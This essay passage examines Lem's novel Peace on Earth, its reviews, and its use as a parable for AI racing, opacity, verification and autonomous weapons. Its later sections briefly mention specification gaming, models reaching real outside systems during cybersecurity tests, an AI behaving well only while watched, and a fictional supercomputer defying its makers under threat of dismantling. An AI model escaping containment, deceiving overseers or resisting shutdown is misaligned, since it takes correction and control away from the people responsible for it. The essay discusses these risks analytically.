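The title is ironic in several ways. *Pacem in terris* ("Peace on Earth") is also the title of an encyclical that Pope John XXIII issued in 1963, six months after the Cuban missile crisis. It argued that lasting peace depends on mutual trust, not on an equal balance of arms. At the end of Lem's novel, states have that balance but no more reason than before to trust each other. None can guide a missile or summon its arsenal from the Moon, so modern war is impossible for now, though rifles still work. The first state to rebuild its computers would have the kind of lead that started the arms race.

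The critic Jerzy Jarzębski compares this finale with three other works by Lem that involve the destruction of information. In *The Invincible*, the metal flies erase human memories. In *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* (1961), an agent brought back from one of the moons of Uranus turns the world's paper to dust, and civilization collapses. In "Professor A. Donda", another Tichy story, humanity stores so much information that it reaches a critical mass and vanishes from every computer at once. *Memoirs Found in a Bathtub* is the closest parallel, since in both books explorers carry the cause home by accident. In "Professor A. Donda", the information destroys itself without any enemy or infection. Jarzębski called his afterword to *Peace on Earth* "Planetary Callotomy", which extends Tichy's injury to the whole world. The comparison works only partly, because Tichy's memory survives in a place he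 can't easily reach, whereas the Earth's records are gone.

### Lem's two accounts of the book

In a commentary on the novel, Lem denied that it was political fiction, though it might look like it. He said he had wanted to imagine two independent consciousnesses developing in one brain. He had studied the professional literature at length for this, and he estimated that the result was 80 per cent science and 20 per cent invention. That estimate seems about right for Tichy's symptoms. The invented part would have to include the weapon and the one-sided loss of memory.

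His 1986 answers to Csicsery-Ronay suggest otherwise. He gives three possible reasons for returning to plot in *Peace on Earth* and two other novels: East-West hostility, missile defence and his "personal dilemmas as a Pole". Poland's government had declared martial law in December 1981, and Lem was living in Vienna by the time he finished the book. He also argues in the interview that mutual distrust drives arms races, but he calls this the main point of *Fiasco*, a novel he wrote soon after *Peace on Earth* about a disastrous attempt to contact an alien civilization. The argument fits the politics of *Peace on Earth* just as well, and Meslant's book makes much the same one, but Lem did not say that he wrote *Peace on Earth* to prove it.

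One account concerns what Lem wanted to explore and the other what may have set him writing, so they conflict less than they seem to. He also warned Csicsery-Ronay against relying on either kind of explanation. He said that he began his books with a loose bunch of ideas and no plan, and that his answers could give the false impression that he had worked out the themes beforehand. When he started *Solaris*, his 1961 novel about a planet covered by a living ocean, he didn't know there would be an ocean.

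## How the novel has been read as a parable of AI, 1994 to 2026

The first American reviewers read *Peace on Earth* as a satire of the nuclear arms race. Publishers Weekly wrote in August 1994 that the lunar scenes let Lem "skewer military thinking and arms-race politics" and that his treatment of the Cold War "in no way seems dated". A month earlier, Kirkus Reviews had linked the novel to the future weapons in *One Human Minute* and said that Lem "doesn't so much write novels as conduct thought experiments". The Boston Phoenix's critic was more interested in Tichy's brain and called the novel "a futuristic version of Dr. Jekyll and Mr. Hyde", as quoted on Open Road Media's page for the book.

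None of these critics treated the lunar machines as a forecast about AI. That isn't surprising, since in 1994 warheads already existed, while no program could design a weapon on its own.

### Later readers

Robin Murphy's 2022 review for Robohub assesses the novel's robotics. Murphy describes how robots could shrink in the way Lem imagined. Engineers first make sensors and motors smaller, then take most of the computing out of each robot and spread it across the group, until the robot is a crowd of simple machines that can form a larger shape. Murphy prefers Lem's version to "Second Variety" (1953), Philip K. Dick's story about military robots that evolve unsupervised. The two writers' machines may develop so differently because they have different enemies. Dick's robots hunt soldiers, so the models that pass for human do best, while Lem's mostly fight other machines and gain little by looking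 like people.

Murphy's main technical objection is that Tichy couldn't control a dachshund-shaped remote just by moving his own body in the sensor suit. Lem worked out how a remote might change shape, but he assumed that Tichy could operate any shape this way. A dachshund has four legs, different joints and eyes close to the ground, so Tichy's movements wouldn't correspond to the robot's. Operators tire quickly even with humanoid robots, and in a robotics challenge run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, a single humanoid often needed several operators. Murphy concludes that Tichy would need a program to turn his intentions into a dog's movements, which was still an open research problem in 2022. Such a program would also make the inspection less independent, because Tichy would be examining one set of machines through another.

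Murphy also thinks Lem makes politicians a bigger threat than robots. Most of the plot supports this, since politicians sign the treaty and their intelligence services hunt Tichy, but the dust does more damage than any of them.

Culture.pl describes the novel's clouds of insect-like machines as slowly becoming reality. Marginal Revolution's *Stanislaw Lem foresaw drones*, a June 2026 post on an economics blog, makes a similar claim but quotes Lem's *One Human Minute* instead of the novel. In one passage, a flying synsect "combined plane, pilot, and missile in one miniature whole", which fairly describes a small attack drone that steers itself. Another passage concerns weapons that need no link to a command centre. Armies now have a practical reason to want such weapons, because jamming a drone's radio doesn't block decisions the drone makes on board. The post also includes Lem's "self-bonding"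 armies, which assemble on the battlefield, a capability far beyond today's drones.

In *Artificial instinct*, the philosopher Zebrowski (2021) complains that researchers in AI ethics keep starting from Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics, and would rather start from Lem. The laws require a robot to protect people, obey them and preserve itself, in that order. *Moral Machines* (2009), a standard book on the subject, has at least eighteen pages on them, and *Robot Ethics* (2012) mentions them thirteen times in nine chapters. Yet Asimov wrote his stories to show how robots could follow such laws and still go wrong. Lem's robots lie, sulk and philosophize because their makers wanted something like a human mind and got its flaws as well.

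This is a good argument against Asimov's laws but a weaker one for replacing them with Lem's stories, which contain warnings but no method. One story Zebrowski discusses, "How the World Was Saved", does illustrate a problem engineers now study. A machine that can make anything beginning with the letter *n* is told to make Nothing, and it starts removing the world. In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) call this kind of failure specification gaming, in which a system satisfies its instructions in a way that defeats their purpose.

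Some of Zebrowski's article has aged badly. It gives no credence to superintelligent AI outside narrow tasks, but by November 2026 OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on it. Zebrowski also admires Lem's joke, in "The Upside-Down Evolution", about AI enthusiasts who program computers for "stupid conversations with not too bright people". The most capable general systems of 2026 were developed from programs trained to continue text, so the enthusiasts were closer to the right approach than Lem thought.

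Lem's forecasts were better in *Summa Technologiae* (1964). *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop* (Brown, 2026) shows that he expected people to evolve intelligent machines instead of designing them, and to use them as "black boxes" whose workings they didn't know. He thought approximate reasoning would come before strict logic, and he named perceptrons, simple networks that learn from examples, as a promising start. Frank Rosenblatt had already built a perceptron when Lem backed the idea, but most AI researchers spent much of the next two decades on hand-written rules.

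Of these later readers, only Murphy and Culture.pl discuss *Peace on Earth* itself. Zebrowski relies on the robot stories and "The Upside-Down Evolution", while Brown relies on *Summa Technologiae*, *The Invincible* and *Golem XIV*, Lem's 1973 story about a military supercomputer. Technical writing on AI rarely cites the novel directly, and Murphy's review appears to be the only substantial example.

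Writers on AI risk have quoted *The Investigation* more often than *Peace on Earth*, for its passage about two brains growing on either side of an ocean. In 2024 a commenter posted the passage in reply to an article on the AI race by the physicist Max Tegmark. One reader called it "chillingly prophetic" and took its moral to be that the only winning move is not to play. Another objected that Lem's character instead recommends "agreement at any price". A third asked how so many parties could ever reach an agreement. Nobody in the exchange mentioned *Peace on Earth*, in which Lem describes such an agreement and how it fails.

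### Three comparisons with current AI

None of these writers compares the novel with a particular event in AI. Neither Lem nor his critics made the three comparisons below.

**Racing and verification.** Lem's treaty tries to stop a race by forbidding anyone to look at the results, whereas the AI companies' proposals depend on looking. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested that labs set common limits, defined partly by perplexity, and that each lab not cross a limit until it was good enough at understanding and monitoring its models.

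Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text. If the model gives the words that actually come next the probabilities *p*₁ to *p*ₙ, then

loss = −(ln *p*₁ + … + ln *p*ₙ) / *n*

perplexity = *e*^loss

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one in ten has a perplexity of 10, the same as picking at random from ten equally likely words. If the probability is one in two, the perplexity is 2. Lower perplexity is better because it means the model gave the correct words higher probabilities.

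Kaplan (2026) responded for Anthropic on 4 December with *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, which published the company's loss curve and offered to work on shared measures. But he wrote that basing a limit on loss has three drawbacks, which a complete system for pacing AI would need to mitigate. One is that loss covers only the first stage of training, when a model learns to predict text. In the second stage, reinforcement learning, the model learns to solve problems and write code, so a lab that had reached the limit could keep improving its models by spending more on that stage.

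Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*, estimated the size of this loophole using models whose weights anyone can download. Among models with the same perplexity, scores on a combined index of benchmarks rose 52 per cent as fast as scores at the open-weight frontier, with a 95 per cent interval of 35 to 75 per cent. At that rate, a year under a perplexity cap would bring about six months of ordinary progress, with a range of four to nine months. Ivanov doubts that the figure applies directly to the leading labs. The true slowdown could well be smaller, because a cap would give labs a reason to move money and staff into work it didn't restrict.

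A perplexity cap thus has the weakness of the treaties that Meslant mocks in the novel, which list particular weapons while engineers invent others. It would also give labs the knowledge that Lem's diplomats wanted to suppress, because a published curve that helps outsiders check a limit also shows each lab whether it is behind. Publishing still looks better than the secrecy in Lem's novel, which would leave each lab guessing about its rivals. Kaplan writes that people must avoid "recursive self-improvement without human oversight", in which AI builds better AI with nobody in charge. Lem's treaty requires something very similar on the Moon.

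**Opacity.** Nobody designed the later lunar weapons, so nobody knows how they work. Neural networks have a similar problem. A network's behaviour depends on a huge number of adjustable values, called weights, which engineers don't set by hand. A training program measures the network's error, calculates how the error would change if each weight rose slightly, and then adjusts them all:

new weight = old weight − step size × slope

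If the error rises by 0.5 for each unit added to a weight, and the step size is 0.1, the program lowers that weight by 0.05. After many such steps the network works, but the engineers can't explain how. Pachocki's plan, which would make labs wait until they understood their models better, is evidence that this was still a problem in November 2026.

Natural selection has no such slope to follow. Variants arise at random, and only some survive. Reinforcement learning is closer to what happens on the Moon, because the model makes many attempts and training strengthens whatever scored well. But people still choose how attempts are scored, and they can stop the process. They can also read every weight, run the network again on the same input, and alter one part to see what changes. On the Moon, the law forbids that kind of study. The states could repeal the law and send in scientists, though Meslant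 doubts that the scientists would understand what they found. Engineers already have full access to their networks and still find them hard to understand.

In the novel, the dust reaches Earth because the Lunar Agency sends someone to check on the machines. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models had gained access to real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. In both cases, containment failed during an inspection. This may not be a coincidence, since an inspector has to make some contact with what is being inspected, and a test of hacking skill has to give the model something to hack. A more realistic test reveals more, but a mistake in its setup can also do more harm. The consequences are very different, because a company can shut down a model that runs on its own computers, while nobody in the novel can recall the dust.

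### Objections to the parable

Lem's weapons have artificial instinct and don't need a human-like mind, so they arguably have little to do with systems that converse, plan and write software. But a machine can do great harm without understanding anything, and Lem himself rejected the idea of thinking machines in revolt. In a passage that Brown quotes from *Summa Technologiae*, he calls it a myth that treats machines as people, and expects instead "surprises, problems, and dangers that we cannot even imagine today". The difference still limits the parable, because a system that can reason about its overseers might behave well only while they are watching, a problem the novel's dust doesn't pose. *Golem XIV* is closer to that worry, since its supercomputer refuses to serve the Pentagon's aims even when its makers threaten to dismantle it.

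Another objection is that nobody in the novel plans the disaster, while many warnings about AI concern a system that deliberately takes power. The Kirkus Reviews critic describes the ending as an invasion for which the weapons "used" Tichy, but the dust shows no sign of having a plan. The novel is therefore poor evidence for or against deliberate takeover. It fits what Grey and Segerie call systemic risks, which arise from the way AI becomes part of society and don't require any single system to misbehave. One of their examples is enfeeblement, in which people come to depend on machines for mental work they once did themselves. Lem's Earth has gone a long way in that direction before the dust arrives. Grey and Segerie also list race dynamics among the pressures that make every kind of risk worse, because competitors release systems before testing them properly.

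The hardest objection to answer is that people design today's autonomous weapons and decide where to use them. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, sorts weapons by the human's role. A pistol fires only when someone pulls the trigger. With a self-aiming rifle, a person picks the target and the machine may choose when to fire. A sentry gun selects and attacks targets once switched on, which makes it autonomous. The entry also describes a hypothetical class of machines with something like moral agency, but concludes that only "tools wielded by operators" exist today. It cites nothing later than 2024, but its point that people build and field these weapons still holds.

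Operators may have less control than the word "tool" suggests. According to the same entry, people monitor and react far more slowly than systems such as the US Navy's Phalanx gun or Israel's Iron Dome missile defence. People decide to switch such a weapon on, but it may then act too fast for anyone to correct. The entry also notes that companies working on self-driving cars improve the computer vision that weapons use, so some military progress happens without a military decision. None of these developments has produced weapons that design their own successors. For now, the novel's treaty and first micro-weapons have closer real-world counterparts than its later micro-weapons do.

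### The UN talks in late 2026

The states in Lem's novel ban all weapons on Earth, while real diplomats have been trying to agree on rules for autonomous weapons alone. The 128 countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers, met in Geneva for a week in November 2026. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’* that they finished at 4:30 a.m. on Saturday 21 November without a mandate to negotiate a binding treaty. They agreed to "elaborate" an instrument under international humanitarian law, which could be binding or optional. A group of government experts will report back in 2028.

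Nearly 100 countries had wanted to negotiate a binding ban, according to *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026). But the convention works by consensus, and Russia used this to block formal negotiations all week, so delegates talked informally. The United States proposed five more years of talks on optional guidelines. EU diplomats said that Britain, Israel, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also resisted binding rules. Supporters of a ban, including Austria and Brazil, softened their positions in the last hours because they feared leaving with nothing.

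Switzerland's foreign ministry called the mandate a significant step forward. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed to start negotiating a binding instrument at once. The Red Cross has the better case, because by the time the experts report in 2028, armies will have had two more years to develop the weapons they describe. This is Meslant's argument that diplomats move more slowly than engineers. The month before the conference, the Pentagon set up an Autonomous Warfare Command.
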